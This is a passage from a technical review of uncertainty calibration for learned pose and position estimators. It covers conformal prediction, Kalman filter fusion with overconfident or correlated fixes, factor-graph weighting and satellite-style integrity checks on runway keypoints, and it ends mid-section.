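In all three models, Gaussian scaling improved the variances but worsened the average coverage, as in the Student-t example. The Student-t version has a separate parameter for the tails, so it can fit both better, although in the last model its ENCE was slightly higher than before correction.

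The heavy tails probably come in part from how YOLO-Pose networks learn their keypoints. Their loss levels off for large errors, so a badly wrong keypoint has almost no influence on training. The influence is proportional to $u\,e^{-u^2/2}$, where $u$ is the error relative to the object's size and the keypoint's tolerance. An error of 4 has about 1/450 of the influence of an error of 1, whereas under squared error it would have four times the influence. The researchers also tried a modified loss that makes the errors more Gaussian. It improved calibration in the middle of the distribution but not at the extremes, and it made the keypoints slightly less accurate.

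YOLO26-Pose's built-in uncertainty estimate was much less informative. Its expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) was 39% for both model sizes and still at least 32% after scaling. It gives each keypoint its own spread but uses the same correlation pattern for all of them.

The study also used the covariances to prune uncertain keypoints before any further calculation. It chose the cut-off on held-out data to separate accurate keypoints from inaccurate ones as well as possible. Pruning kept 83–84% of the keypoints and reduced the large YOLO-NAS-Pose model's ENCE after Gaussian scaling from 8.1% to 6.1%. The biggest gains were for knees and ankles, where the network often confused left and right. Average coverage hardly changed, and with the Student-t distribution it became slightly worse, because the heavy tails had already allowed for the errors that pruning removed.

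### From runway keypoints to an aircraft's position

The same study applied the method to aircraft landing, using more than a million real images from onboard cameras. The images covered approaches to several airports, by day and by night, from about 6,000 m away to touchdown. The small YOLO-NAS-Pose network located the four corners of each runway, and a weighted PnP calculation then gave the aircraft's position and its covariance. Differential GPS supplied the reference position. The study used only Gaussian scaling here because the aircraft's navigation filter requires Gaussian errors.

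The Gaussian fitted the runway keypoints much better than the keypoints on people, with coverage close to nominal. Runway corners vary less in appearance than people's joints, and other objects hide them less often. The aircraft's position covariances were less well calibrated than the keypoint covariances. The researchers attribute this to the conversion from keypoints to position, which assumes a linear relation that becomes inaccurate when a distant runway covers few pixels, and treats the camera's lens parameters and mounting as exact. Better keypoint covariances would not fix either problem, so correcting the position covariance would require held-out position errors in metres.

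Fog was a more serious problem. On a foggy approach to Charlotte Douglas International Airport, in conditions unlike the training data, the system failed on several images, and its predicted covariances did not consistently reflect the failures. A constant scale factor cannot help, because the failed images need a much larger correction than the good ones.

### How conformal prediction sets the size of a region

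Conformal prediction takes the size of an uncertainty region directly from sorted held-out errors, without assuming a Gaussian or any other distribution. For a permitted miss rate δ, it works as follows:

1. Choose a score that measures how wrong an estimate is, such as the position error in metres or the Mahalanobis distance.
2. Calculate the score for each of *n* held-out cases and sort the results from smallest to largest, $s_{(1)}\le\dots\le s_{(n)}$.
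3. Take the score at position *k* as the threshold:

$$q=s_{(k)},\qquad k=\lceil(1-\delta)(n+1)\rceil$$

4. For a new estimate, the region consists of all poses whose score would be at most *q*.

The brackets mean rounding up. With 99 held-out errors and a miss rate of 10%, *k* is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the 90th smallest error sets the size of the region. If that error is 0.40 m, the region is a circle or sphere of radius 0.40 m around each new estimate. If the score is the Mahalanobis distance, the region is an ellipse or ellipsoid that grows and shrinks with the stated covariance.

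The guarantee depends only on the rank order of the errors. If the new error comes from the same source as the 99 held-out ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% probability of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee holds even if the network is poor, although the region will then be large.

Very small miss rates require a lot of data, because the threshold is the *k*th smallest of *n* held-out errors and *k* cannot be larger than *n*. A miss rate of one in 100,000 needs at least 99,999 held-out errors, and with exactly that many, the largest error is the threshold. With fewer, the guarantee holds only if the region is unbounded. If a car's errors persist for about ten seconds, collecting 99,999 roughly independent ones takes around 280 hours of driving. A rate of one in 10⁸ would take around 280,000 hours.

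The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets that a tester might have collected. Yang and Pavone (2023), in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*, give the distribution of the true coverage C for one particular set:

$$C\sim\text{Beta}(n+1-h,\;h),\qquad h=\lfloor(n+1)\delta\rfloor$$

If a nominal 90% region is calibrated on 99 held-out errors, there is a 95% chance that its true coverage is between about 83% and 95%. There is even less certainty about rare misses when the calibration set is the smallest permitted. For a target miss rate of one in 100,000, that is 99,999 errors, which leaves a 37% chance that the true miss rate is above the target and a 5% chance that it is more than three times the target.

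### Turning keypoint regions into pose regions

Yang and Pavone estimated the pose of household objects relative to a camera. For each keypoint, their network produces a heatmap of the probability that the keypoint lies at each pixel. In one version, a keypoint's score is its error in pixels multiplied by the highest probability in its heatmap, and the image's score is the largest keypoint score. Applying a threshold to this score gives each keypoint a circular region around its most likely pixel, which is smaller when the network is more confident. Because the threshold applies to the largest keypoint score, all the circles contain their true keypoints at once in at least 90% of images.

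The pose region consists of every pose that would place all the keypoints inside their circles. It contains the true pose exactly when the circles contain all the true keypoints, so the region and the circles have the same coverage. This method avoids the linear approximation used for covariances, but the region has no simple shape. Yang and Pavone sample poses from it, average them, and calculate how far any pose in the region could be from that average. That calculation took about eight seconds.

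Yang and Pavone calibrated on 200 images of eight objects and tested on 1,214 images. Coverage was generally within five percentage points of the target, for targets of both 90% and 60%. The test images included the 200 calibration images, which would have pulled the measured coverage towards the target. Many of the error bounds were reasonably tight, but some allowed a rotation error of 180°, so they did not constrain orientation at all. Most of these were for an egg box that Yang and Pavone believe was labelled inconsistently in the dataset. Its keypoint regions were ten times larger than those of the other objects, because they had to contain the wrong labels too.

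Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues (2023), in *Lightweight, Uncertainty-Aware Conformalized Visual Odometry*, compared four designs for small robots with little computing power:

- Separate intervals: a model predicts a lower and an upper limit, $Q_l$ and $Q_h$, for each of the six pose numbers. The score of a true value *y* is $\max(Q_l-y,\;y-Q_h)$, which is positive outside the interval and negative inside it. Both limits then move outwards by the threshold, or inwards if it is negative.
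- Sets of cells: the method divides each axis into cells, narrower in places the robot often visits, and a classifier chooses the possible ones. The result can have several separate parts, which suits places that look alike.
- Joint regions: a generative network learns how the six numbers vary together, with Monte Carlo dropout supplying extra training examples.
- Joint training: one network learns the pose and its limits together, with a loss that rewards both narrow intervals and correct coverage.

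Stutts and colleagues rate the separate intervals as the least accurate. They rate the two joint designs as the most accurate, but these also require the most computation. They report that the regions consistently contained the true pose in simulations with different datasets, networks and types of noise.

If separate intervals for each of the six pose dimensions have 90% coverage and their errors are independent, all six are correct only 53% of the time. If the errors are dependent, this can fall as low as 40%. To guarantee 90% coverage of the full pose, each interval needs 98.3% coverage.

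The same issue affects *Provably Guaranteed Polytopic Uncertainty Quantification for SLAM* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). SLAM, or simultaneous localisation and mapping, means building a map while finding one's position in it. The method encloses each landmark in a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and uses conformal prediction to set its size. It then calculates which poses are consistent with the observed landmarks, uses those poses to add new landmarks, and carries the uncertainty regions forward from one image to the next. The landmarks come from a conventional feature detector, not a learned one.

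In a simulation with about 15 landmarks per image, the polytope regions contained every true pose and landmark over 20 images. The nominal 99% ellipsoids from a conventional Gaussian method missed 9 of 20 poses and 26 of 120 landmarks. The polytopes were generally larger than the ellipsoids. However, with only about five landmarks per image, the ellipsoids grew faster than the polytopes when the robot calculated each pose from the previous one.

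Zeng and colleagues also tested the method on realistic computer-generated rooms, with a miss rate of 1% per landmark match and 15 matches per pair of images. The regions enclosed the true path and map. However, if the landmark errors are independent, all 15 matches are within their limits only 86% of the time, and all the matches across 20 pairs of images are within their limits only 5% of the time. The regions therefore probably held largely because the polytopes add extra room. A 99% guarantee for each pose would need a miss rate of one in 1,500 per match, and so at least 1,499 held-out errors.

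The calibration used the true camera movement to remove false matches. A robot in operation does not know this movement, so it could encounter false matches worse than any in the held-out data. Adding landmarks to the map also took 9.3 seconds per step, and the regions grew quickly unless the robot returned to a place it had mapped.

### Correlated frames and changing conditions

The rank argument requires exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the held-out errors and the new error is equally likely. Independent errors from the same conditions are exchangeable. Yang and Pavone argue that their images are too, because the people who recorded them took at most one from each equal section of the space of possible views. Yang and Pavone also warn that calibrating on a single video typically breaks exchangeability, because neighbouring frames resemble each other.

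Driving data comes mostly from videos in which nearby frames tend to have similar errors. If 99 held-out frames come from the same ten seconds of driving, their errors may provide roughly as much information as one independent error, and the 90th smallest error describes only that stretch of road.

A change in conditions can make a calibrated range even less reliable. For the car whose error has a standard deviation of 0.05 m in clear weather and 0.30 m in snow, a 95% range calibrated in clear weather contains only 26% of the errors in snow. Calibrating on a realistic mixture of weather would restore 95% coverage overall, but not in snow alone.

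Pathak and Seifi (2026), in *Adaptive Geodesic Conformal Prediction for Egocentric Camera Pose Estimation*, found signs of such changes in recordings from head-worn cameras. They predicted the camera's pose 10 to 30 frames ahead with three methods, for 12 people working in kitchens. They set the threshold for a 90% region on the first half of each person's recordings and tested it on the second half. Overall coverage was about 91%, but it was only about 60% in the quarter of frames with the largest errors.

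The paper presents the gap between 90% coverage overall and 60% coverage on the quarter of frames with the largest errors as a failure of using a single threshold, but the gap follows directly from selecting frames by error. With one threshold, the misses are always the frames with the largest errors. If 10% of all frames are misses, they all fall in that quarter, which leaves 15 of every 25 frames there covered, or 60%. Any localiser with a single threshold and correct 90% coverage would give the same result.

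Coverage in the top quarter ranged from 24% to 86% between people. By the same arithmetic, overall coverage must have ranged from about 81% to 96%, even though each person's threshold came from their own data in the same kind of setting. Even half an hour of one person's activity may not be a reliable guide to the next half hour.

One way to handle correlated frames is to treat a whole drive as a single case and use the largest score in the drive as its score. If the drives are exchangeable, 99 of them give a region that contains the true location throughout a new drive with 90% probability, however correlated the frames within a drive are. But each drive then counts as only one data point, and the region must be large enough to cover a drive's worst frame.

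### Adaptive regions and their limits

Adaptive methods change the size of the region with the difficulty of each case or with recent errors. Pathak and Seifi divide each error $s_i$ by a predicted difficulty $\sigma_i$ before sorting, and multiply the resulting threshold by the difficulty of the new frame:

$$\tilde s_i=\frac{s_i}{\sigma_i},\qquad \text{limit for a new frame}=\tilde q\,\sigma$$

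A network first learned to predict the size of the error from images, using 56,000 frames from one person. A second, smaller network learned to reproduce those predictions from the camera's speed, acceleration and other features of its motion, so the system doesn't need images to estimate the error during operation.

In one test, they calibrated on one person and tested on four others, predicting ten frames ahead:

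| Method | Overall coverage | Coverage in the quarter with the largest errors |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 93.8% | 75.1% |
| Adaptive | 93.5% | 92.9% |

Both methods missed about the same number of frames. With one threshold, all the misses were in the quarter of frames with the largest errors, and they made up 6.2% of all frames. With the adaptive method, misses in that quarter made up only 1.8% of all frames, and most of the other misses were small errors in frames the system had judged easy. Here the improvement is real, because the definition of the quarter no longer determines the result.

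The test does not show how well this would work for a learned localiser, because the predictor assumed that the camera would keep moving at constant velocity. Its errors depend directly on motion, which the difficulty estimate also uses. Coverage above 90% is also not evidence of a general guarantee for new people, because the person used for calibration had the largest typical errors of the 12, which makes the regions conservative for everyone else.

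Dividing by the difficulty estimate still requires exchangeable data. If fog produces errors unlike any in the data used to fit that estimate, the region can stay small while the error grows, as happened with the aircraft covariances at Charlotte.

A different approach adjusts the miss rate during operation. The system starts with $\delta_1=\delta$ and updates it after each step:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\gamma(\delta-m_t)$$

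where $m_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. A lower $\delta_t$ gives a larger region. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers $\delta_t$ by 0.009 and each success raises it by 0.001, so nine successes balance one miss. If $\delta_t$ falls below zero, the region becomes unlimited and cannot miss, and if it rises above one, the region is empty and always misses. The value therefore stays close to the range from 0 to 1. Adding up the updates over *T* steps gives a limit on how far the average miss rate can be from its target:

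$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T m_t-\delta\right|=\frac{|\delta_{T+1}-\delta_1|}{\gamma T}\le\frac{\max(\delta_1,1-\delta_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

After 10,000 steps, the average is within 0.9 percentage points of 10%. This holds for any sequence of errors, however correlated, so the errors need not be exchangeable.

The rule requires the true error after each step, which a moving vehicle does not normally have. It could use satellite positions where these are reliable, but the car depends most on the learned localiser where they are not. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average. If a car drives into snow and every region misses, it takes about a dozen misses before the region becomes unlimited, and until then the car relies on regions that are wrong. When the target miss rate is very low, the guarantee is of little use for a long time, because with the same γ the limit on the average's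 deviation from the target reaches one in 100,000 only after about ten million steps.

None of these methods limits how far outside the region the true position can be. A 90% region meets its guarantee whether the other 10% of true positions are 1 cm or 10 m beyond its edge.

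## Combining a learned position estimate with other sensors

A vehicle usually combines its learned localiser's position estimates with odometry, inertial sensors and, where reception allows, satellite positions. Many systems do this with a Kalman filter, which gives more weight to sources with smaller reported covariance. If the localiser is overconfident, the combined position becomes less accurate and the filter underestimates its error.

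### The Kalman update

The filter alternates between two steps. It predicts the new position from odometry or a model of the vehicle's motion, which adds uncertainty, and then corrects the prediction with a new measurement. For one coordinate, suppose the prediction is *m* with standard deviation *p*, and the localiser supplies a position, or fix, *z* with a stated standard deviation *r*. The updated position is

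$$x=m+K(z-m),\qquad K=\frac{p^2}{p^2+r^2}$$

The gain *K* is the fraction of the innovation, *z* − *m*, that the filter adds to its prediction. If both sources are equally uncertain, *K* is 0.5 and the result is their average. The stated variance after the update is

$$\sigma^2=(1-K)\,p^2=\frac{p^2r^2}{p^2+r^2}$$

For several quantities, such as position, speed and heading, *x* becomes a vector with covariance *P*. The prediction step is

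$$\bar x=Fx,\qquad \bar P=FPF^\top+Q$$

where *F* describes how the quantities change between steps and *Q* is the uncertainty added by the motion. The update is

$$S=H\bar PH^\top+R,\qquad K=\bar PH^\top S^{-1}$$

$$x=\bar x+K(z-H\bar x),\qquad P=(I-KH)\bar P$$

The matrix *H* selects the quantities that the sensor measures, and the learned covariance serves as *R*. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) shows how to stack several sensors into one update, with a block of *R* for each. A sensor whose block has smaller variances gets more weight.

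The update also changes quantities that the localiser does not measure, such as speed. Suppose a car's predicted position and speed have standard deviations of 0.5 m and 0.2 m/s and a correlation of 0.8. If a fix has a stated error of 0.1 m and differs from the predicted position by 0.5 m, it changes the speed estimate by 0.15 m/s. A bad fix therefore also makes the next prediction less accurate.

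*Recursive KalmanNet* (2025) lists the filter's assumptions as linear models and independent, white (uncorrelated over time), Gaussian noise of known covariance. The Gaussian assumption matters least for the position estimate itself. *Pose Tracking with a Foundation Pose Model* (Lu, Sijan and colleagues, 2026) derives the gain without it, by finding the linear combination with the smallest variance. However, the accuracy of a 95% region computed from the resulting covariance still depends on the shape of the error distribution. Wu and Campbell use a mixture of Gaussians instead, in filters they tested in snow and at night.

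### The effect of an overconfident fix

Suppose the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and the localiser states 0.1 m when its real error is also 0.5 m. The gain is 0.96, so the filter almost replaces its prediction with the fix. If the two errors are independent, the real variance after the update is

$$\sigma_{\text{real}}^2=(1-K)^2p^2+K^2r_{\text{real}}^2$$

The filter's calculated error is 0.10 m, but its actual error is 0.48 m. If the learned position estimate had been given its correct error of 0.5 m, the filter would have averaged the two sources and its error would have been 0.35 m.

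| Stated error of the fix | Real error of the fix | Filter's stated error | Filter's real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.5 m | 0.10 m | 0.48 m |
| 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.35 m | 0.35 m |
| 0.5 m | 0.1 m | 0.35 m | 0.25 m |
| 0.1 m | 0.1 m | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |

In the first case, the filter's error exceeds the 0.57 m limit about 24% of the time, although the filter appears to meet the freeway requirement of 0.10 m. In the third row, underconfidence means the filter makes too little use of a good position fix, but the stated error is still large enough to cover the actual error.

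The formula for the filter's stated variance does not contain the measurement *z*, so a fix 3 m from the prediction reduces that variance as much as a fix that agrees with it. The filter needs a separate check to detect the disagreement.

### A learned covariance in a drone's filter

*Aleatoric Uncertainty from AI-based 6D Object Pose Predictors for Object-relative State Estimation* (Jantos, Weiss and Steinbrener, 2025) tests learned covariances on a drone that inspects power poles. A network finds the insulators in each camera image and estimates their poses relative to the camera. Jantos and colleagues froze this network and added two small output branches to predict variances for position and rotation. The branches increased processing time on an onboard computer by 0.6%. An extended Kalman filter, which applies the update to a linearised model, combined the poses with inertial measurements.

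Relative poses cannot show where the insulators are in the world, so the filter holds one of them fixed as an anchor. With learned covariances, it can switch the anchor to whichever insulator has the lowest stated uncertainty at that moment. The table shows the root-mean-square position error, averaged over flights:

| Covariance of the network's poses | Five simulated flights | Seven real flights |
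|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.140 m | 0.172 m |
| Learned | 0.141 m | 0.179 m |
| Learned, with anchor switching | 0.126 m | 0.146 m |

Replacing the fixed covariance with the learned one made the position estimate slightly worse in six of the seven real flights. The drone stayed about 3.3 m from the pole, and position uncertainty depended mainly on distance, so a fixed covariance may have suited nearly every image. The improvement came from anchor switching, which only requires the network to rank the insulators correctly.

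On a simulated flight, nominal 95% ranges for the insulators contained between 84% and 100% of the errors. But under the paper's formula, these ranges extend only 0.82 standard deviations each way, which would contain 59% of Gaussian errors. If the test used the formula as printed, the estimated standard deviations were generally much too large.

Coverage was worst for objects that look almost symmetrical. For one rotation component, it was 23% for a mug and 31% for a pair of scissors. The mug's orientation is ambiguous when its handle is out of view, and both the errors and the predicted uncertainty rose in those images. In simulated flights around household objects, Jantos and colleagues therefore rejected poses with high predicted uncertainty. Rejecting these poses and using the learned covariance reduced the average position error from 0.425 m to 0.311 m, although the error increased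 in one of the five flights.

Converting the network's output to the filter's coordinates may add another error. The network estimates the object's pose relative to the camera, and the filter uses the inverse, the camera's pose relative to the object. The network's average orientation error on synthetic images was 2°, which can shift the inverted position by 0.12 m at a distance of 3.3 m. Its average position error was 0.03 m. The paper's formula rotates the position covariance but does not add the effect of the orientation error.

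### Errors that persist from frame to frame

A filter can become overconfident even when the localiser's uncertainty estimate is correct for every frame. The Kalman update assumes that errors in successive measurements are independent, but the same misleading reflection or map error may affect several frames in a row.

For example, suppose a stationary car averages *N* fixes, each with a correctly stated standard deviation σ, and every pair of errors has a correlation ρ. The variance of the average is

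$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average})=\sigma^2\left(\frac1N+\frac{N-1}{N}\,\rho\right)$$

Averaging 100 uncorrelated fixes, each with an error of 0.3 m, reduces the error to 0.03 m. If the correlation between each pair of fixes is 0.5, the error is 0.21 m, about the same as averaging two independent fixes, but a filter that assumes independence still computes 0.03 m. Averaging a million fixes would give almost the same 0.21 m error, because half of each fix's variance comes from an offset that they all share.

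Motion limits the filter's overconfidence but does not remove it. If odometry adds an independent error of 0.03 m between frames, the filter gradually gives less weight to old fixes. With the same correlated fixes, its estimated error settles at 0.09 m, while its actual error settles at about 0.23 m.

*TLIO* (2020) multiplies its network's covariances by ten before its filter uses them, even though the network is well calibrated. The network uses inertial data from a headset to estimate how far the wearer moved during the past second. Over about 60,000 test samples, more than 99% of the errors on each axis were within three stated standard deviations, and the stated standard deviations were often slightly too large. The scaling corrects for overlap between the estimates. The filter receives 20 per second, and each covers a full second, so neighbouring estimates share 95% of their data. After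 the scaling, the 20 estimates together have the weight of two independent ones.

The *TLIO* experiments also show why accuracy per frame can be a poor guide for choosing a network. Networks that used a longer stretch of past data made smaller errors in each estimate, but these errors were more strongly correlated. When the researchers added up the estimated movements, the resulting paths were about equally accurate.

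### Remedies for correlated errors

**A bias state.** The filter can estimate the persistent part of the error as an additional quantity *b*:

$$z_k=x_k+b_k+n_k,\qquad b_{k+1}=\varphi\,b_k+w_k$$

Here $n_k$ and $w_k$ are independent noise terms, and φ sets how long the offset lasts. *Influence Diagrams for Robust Multi-Target Tracking* (2025) sets φ below 1, so old errors fade. *Adaptive Relative Pose Estimation Framework with Dual Noise Tuning* (2025) sets φ to 1 for a slowly changing offset in lidar distances. Together with a revised measurement model, this improved the rotation estimates in repeated simulations.

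With a bias state, the filter in the 100-fix example gives the correct uncertainty of 0.21 m. It cannot remove the offset using the learned fixes alone, because they measure only the sum of position and offset. An independent satellite position accurate to 0.05 m would let the filter determine both position and offset to about 0.05 m. The filter can then correct later fixes until the offset changes. A learned localiser's offset might change suddenly when the car turns into another street, and a model that assumes slow change would then be wrong.

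**Inflating the covariance.** Multiplying the stated variances adds no extra state to the filter, but the right factor depends on how many fixes the filter combines. For 100 fixes with a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 50.5. It would also raise the stated error of the first fix from 0.3 m to 2.1 m, so the filter would be slow to use that fix.

The factor can also vary during operation. *Tight Learned Event-Inertial Odometry (TLEIO)* (2026) compares the covariance of recent innovations with the filter's prediction. If the innovations vary more than expected in some direction, it adds the excess to the measurement covariance. This can detect when the network's errors suddenly grow, but like other innovation tests, it can miss a constant offset.

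The filter can thin the measurements by using only every tenth fix, or one every few seconds. This works if the correlation between errors fades in the meantime. If it decays exponentially with a time constant of ten seconds, it takes 30 seconds to fall to 5%, and a car at 30 m/s travels 900 m in that time. Thinning also discards any independent information in the skipped fixes. In the *TLIO* tests, the filter performed better with more frequent updates, so the final version kept all 20 per second and inflated their covariances.

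**Covariance intersection.** This method combines two estimates, *a* and *b*, when nobody knows how their errors are correlated. If their covariances are *A* and *B*, the result is

$$P^{-1}=\omega A^{-1}+(1-\omega)B^{-1},\qquad x=P\left(\omega A^{-1}a+(1-\omega)B^{-1}b\right)$$

where ω is between 0 and 1, usually the value that makes *P* smallest. If *A* and *B* are large enough, *P* is too, whatever the correlation. To see why, write the error of *x* as *P*(ω*u* + (1 − ω)*v*), where *u* and *v* are the two original errors multiplied by $A^{-1}$ and $B^{-1}$. The covariance of a weighted average never exceeds the same weighted average of the covariances. The covariances of *u* and *v* are at most $A^{-1}$ and $B^{-1}$, so the average's covariance is at most $P^{-1}$. The covariance of the error is then at most $PP^{-1}P=P$.

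Suppose one estimate has standard deviations of 0.1 m across the road and 1 m along it, and the other has the reverse. Covariance intersection gives 0.14 m in both directions, compared with 0.10 m for a Kalman update that assumes independence. When only one coordinate is being estimated, covariance intersection can never give a stated error below that of the better source.

Covariance intersection does not protect against an overconfident localiser. In the example with a stated error of 0.1 m and a real error of 0.5 m, it would use the localiser's fix alone, giving a real error of 0.50 m, slightly worse than the Kalman filter's 0.48 m.

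The table compares the methods for 100 fixes of 0.3 m with a correlation of 0.5 and no other information:

| Method | Stated error | Real error |
|---|---|---|
| Assume independence | 0.03 m | 0.21 m |
| Bias state | 0.21 m | 0.21 m |
| Variances multiplied by 10 | 0.09 m | 0.21 m |
| Variances multiplied by 50.5 | 0.21 m | 0.21 m |
| Every tenth fix only | 0.09 m | 0.22 m |
| Covariance intersection, equal weights | 0.30 m | 0.21 m |

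Thinning does badly here because the correlation stays at 0.5 however far apart the fixes are. The bias state gives the right answer because it matches how the example generates its errors.

### How a gate can reject the correct sensor

An innovation gate protects the filter from occasional wild estimates by discarding measurements that are too far from the prediction, meaning those whose normalised innovation squared exceeds a limit. The *TLIO* filter uses a limit of 11.345 for three quantities, which only 1% of correct measurements should exceed.

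The gate tests each measurement against the filter's own stated uncertainty. After the overconfident fix in the earlier example, the filter's stated error is 0.10 m, but its real error is 0.48 m. Suppose a second, independent sensor supplies a position with a correctly stated error of 0.10 m. A 1% gate allows an innovation of up to 0.36 m, so the filter rejects 46% of this sensor's measurements. It rejects them mainly when the filter's own error is large, which is when the correction would help most.

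If the learned localiser repeats the same error in the next frame, its new fix typically differs from the filter's position by only 0.03 m, so the fix easily passes the gate and lowers the filter's stated error further. After ten such fixes with no movement in between, the filter's stated error is 0.03 m and it rejects the correct sensor about 60% of the time.

A wider gate rejects fewer correct measurements but lets in more bad ones. With a limit of five standard deviations, the first rejection rate falls from 46% to 15%. Inflating the measurement covariance also widens the gate. If measurement noise makes up most of *S*, multiplying that covariance by ten means an error must be about three times as large before the filter rejects it.

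Repeated rejections are a useful warning, because a filter with a 1% gate and correct covariances should reject three independent measurements in a row only once in a million attempts. The filter could respond by enlarging its covariance so that the rejected sensor can influence the position again. Separate residual tests on redundant measurements are meant to identify the faulty source, which a large innovation alone does not do.

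### Weights in factor graphs

A factor graph keeps many past poses and estimates them together. Each measurement becomes a factor that links the poses it concerns. The solver looks for the set of poses *X* that minimises

$$J(X)=\sum_k r_k(X)^\top\Sigma_k^{-1}r_k(X)$$

where $r_k$ is the difference between measurement *k* and the value that the poses imply, and $\Sigma_k$ is its stated covariance. For one coordinate with one prediction and one fix, the minimum is the Kalman update. A stated error of 0.1 m gives a fix 25 times the weight of a prediction with 0.5 m, so an overconfident localiser causes the same damage. The advantage is that the solver can later remove a bad measurement and recompute the past poses still in its window.

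Multiplying every covariance in a factor graph by four doubles the standard deviations it reports but leaves the estimated poses unchanged, because the poses depend only on the relative sizes of the covariances. A factor graph can therefore give excellent positions with badly calibrated uncertainty.

In *MAC-I²*, Fei, Qiu and colleagues (2026) show the effect of learning only some of the weights. They estimated a small drone's starting velocity and orientation from 2.5-second stretches of camera and inertial data. For comparison, they replaced one or both learned covariances with the identity matrix, which sets every variance to 1.

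| Camera covariance | Inertial covariance | Velocity error | Rotation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Identity | 0.021 m/s | 0.362° |
| Identity | Learned | 0.053 m/s | 0.240° |
| Learned | Identity | 0.020 m/s | 0.320° |
| Learned | Learned | 0.018 m/s | 0.215° |

Learning only the inertial covariance improved rotation but more than doubled the velocity error, probably because the learned inertial variances are far below 1, so the camera had almost no influence on velocity. Learning both covariances gave the best results. The inertial covariances were at first too small on new recordings, and Fei and colleagues corrected this by retraining the uncertainty part of the network on held-out data.

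Solving for many poses together can still give an overconfident covariance if the measurement errors are correlated over time. *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels* combines satellite and inertial measurements in a factor graph, without a learned localiser. On a 22 km drive in Hong Kong, 79% of the horizontal errors exceeded three stated standard deviations, compared with at most 0.27% for calibrated Gaussian errors. The positions were on average 7.2 m too far north and 2.7 m too far east, probably because of slowly changing errors in the measured distances to the satellites. The covariance assumed that these errors averaged to zero and were independent over time. Because the errors were correlated, the 1,310 positions were equivalent to only about 24 independent samples horizontally and 9 vertically.

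### Correcting the filter's stated error

A filter can also be overconfident because of its own calculations. The extended Kalman filter replaces curved relations with straight-line approximations and usually leaves the resulting error out of its covariance. Tsuei, Soatto and colleagues showed this in simulation in *Learned Uncertainty Calibration for Visual Inertial Localization* (2021). For a weight on a spring, which follows linear equations, 68% of the errors were within one standard deviation as calculated by the filter, which is the correct share. For a car measuring distances and directions to four beacons, the share was between 9% and 59%, depending on the quantity being estimated.

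They then tried to correct the output of a filter that combines camera and inertial data. The corrections used the filter's stated covariance as input and left its position estimates unchanged. To obtain a target covariance for training, they calculated the spread of the real errors over 275 consecutive time steps. The state had nine components, and the table gives the lowest and highest coverage among them:

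| Correction | Errors within one stated standard deviation |
|---|---|
| None | 2–11% |
| One factor for the whole covariance | 30–97% |
| One constant matrix | 56–98% |
| Neural network | 65–76% |

A single factor could not work because the covariance was wrong by different amounts in different components. The constant matrix should have done at least as well as a single factor, but its overall fit was worse, probably because the optimiser found a poor solution. The network came close to the correct 68% for every component. Adding the estimated pose and velocity to its input made little difference, so most of the information needed for the correction was already in the stated covariance.

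The test is narrow because the two test sequences came from the two cameras in a single recording, and all the training recordings used the same equipment in the same environment. Tsuei and colleagues also aligned the estimated path with the reference before measuring the errors, which removed any constant position offset.

Correcting the output makes the stated error match the real error, but does not recover the accuracy lost by using the wrong gain. In the earlier example, it would raise the stated error from 0.10 m to the real value of 0.48 m. Correcting the localiser's covariance before the update would reduce the real error to 0.35 m.

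*Unscented KalmanNet* (2026) therefore makes the correction inside the filter. One network estimates the motion and measurement noise at each step from the filter's internal statistics, and another makes limited changes to the gain. Training rewards accurate estimates, calibrated covariances and innovations of the expected size. In all four examples, the conventional filter with fixed noise was overconfident. Unscented KalmanNet gave more accurate estimates, and its predicted errors were closer to the actual errors.

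Before choosing a correction, a designer needs to know whether the covariance has the wrong size or the estimates have an offset. Yan and colleagues published a journal version of their procedure for this in 2026. The procedure starts with the symmetry test for an offset, and Yan and colleagues subtract the average error if they find one. Two further steps check the size of the covariance:

1. They compare the logarithm of the remaining squared errors with its ideal value. On this scale, a variance that is half the correct value counts as much as one that is double.
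2. If the errors still look too large after the subtraction, they halve and double the stated covariance and compare the effect on two scores. The likelihood score reacts more strongly to overconfidence. The energy score, based on distances between the true position and random samples from the stated distribution, reacts more strongly to underconfidence.

In simulations, the normalised estimation error squared on its own never identified an offset. The simulated offsets were large, between about 1.1 and 3.4 standard deviations, and smaller ones would be harder to find. In a test with real radio measurements, the full procedure gave the right diagnosis at five of six places where the receiver stood still. The procedure needs the true positions, so designers can use it only during testing. The remedy for an offset is a bias state or a correction at its source, such as the map.

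## Detecting faulty estimates and bounding the remaining error

A localiser can pass every calibration test and still be badly wrong, without warning, on rare occasions. Suppose a network finds runway corners with a correctly stated standard deviation of 1 pixel, but in one image in 10,000 it mistakes a taxiway marking for a corner and is off by 100 pixels. The coverage of its 95% region falls only from 95.00% to 94.99%, and a test on 1,000 images has a 90% chance of containing no such mistake. A standard deviation large enough to cover the mistake would make the other 9,999 estimates useless.

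Navigation engineers call such an error a fault because it lies outside the assumed noise model. Faults become more common when conditions differ from the training data, and the stated covariance may not reveal them, as on the foggy approach to Charlotte. In aviation, a test rejects measurements that contradict one another, and a protection level bounds the position error that an undetected fault could cause.

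### How satellite receivers check their measurements

Ground controllers can take up to two hours to correct a faulty satellite signal, so aircraft receivers also check the signals themselves. Their method, receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), uses more measurements than are needed to calculate a position. According to the National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position and five to detect a large error. With six, it may also be able to identify the faulty satellite. Success depends on where the satellites are relative to the receiver.

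*Solution separation versus residual-based RAIM* (Joerger, Chan and Pervan, 2014) derives and compares the two main versions of RAIM. Residual-based RAIM computes one position from all the measurements and tests how badly they disagree with it. Solution separation computes the position again without the suspect measurements and tests how far it moves. Researchers at Stanford and Airbus have adapted the residual-based version to runway images.

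### The residual test for runway keypoints

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to find the four corners of a runway and to state a standard deviation for each pixel coordinate. The test then works as follows:
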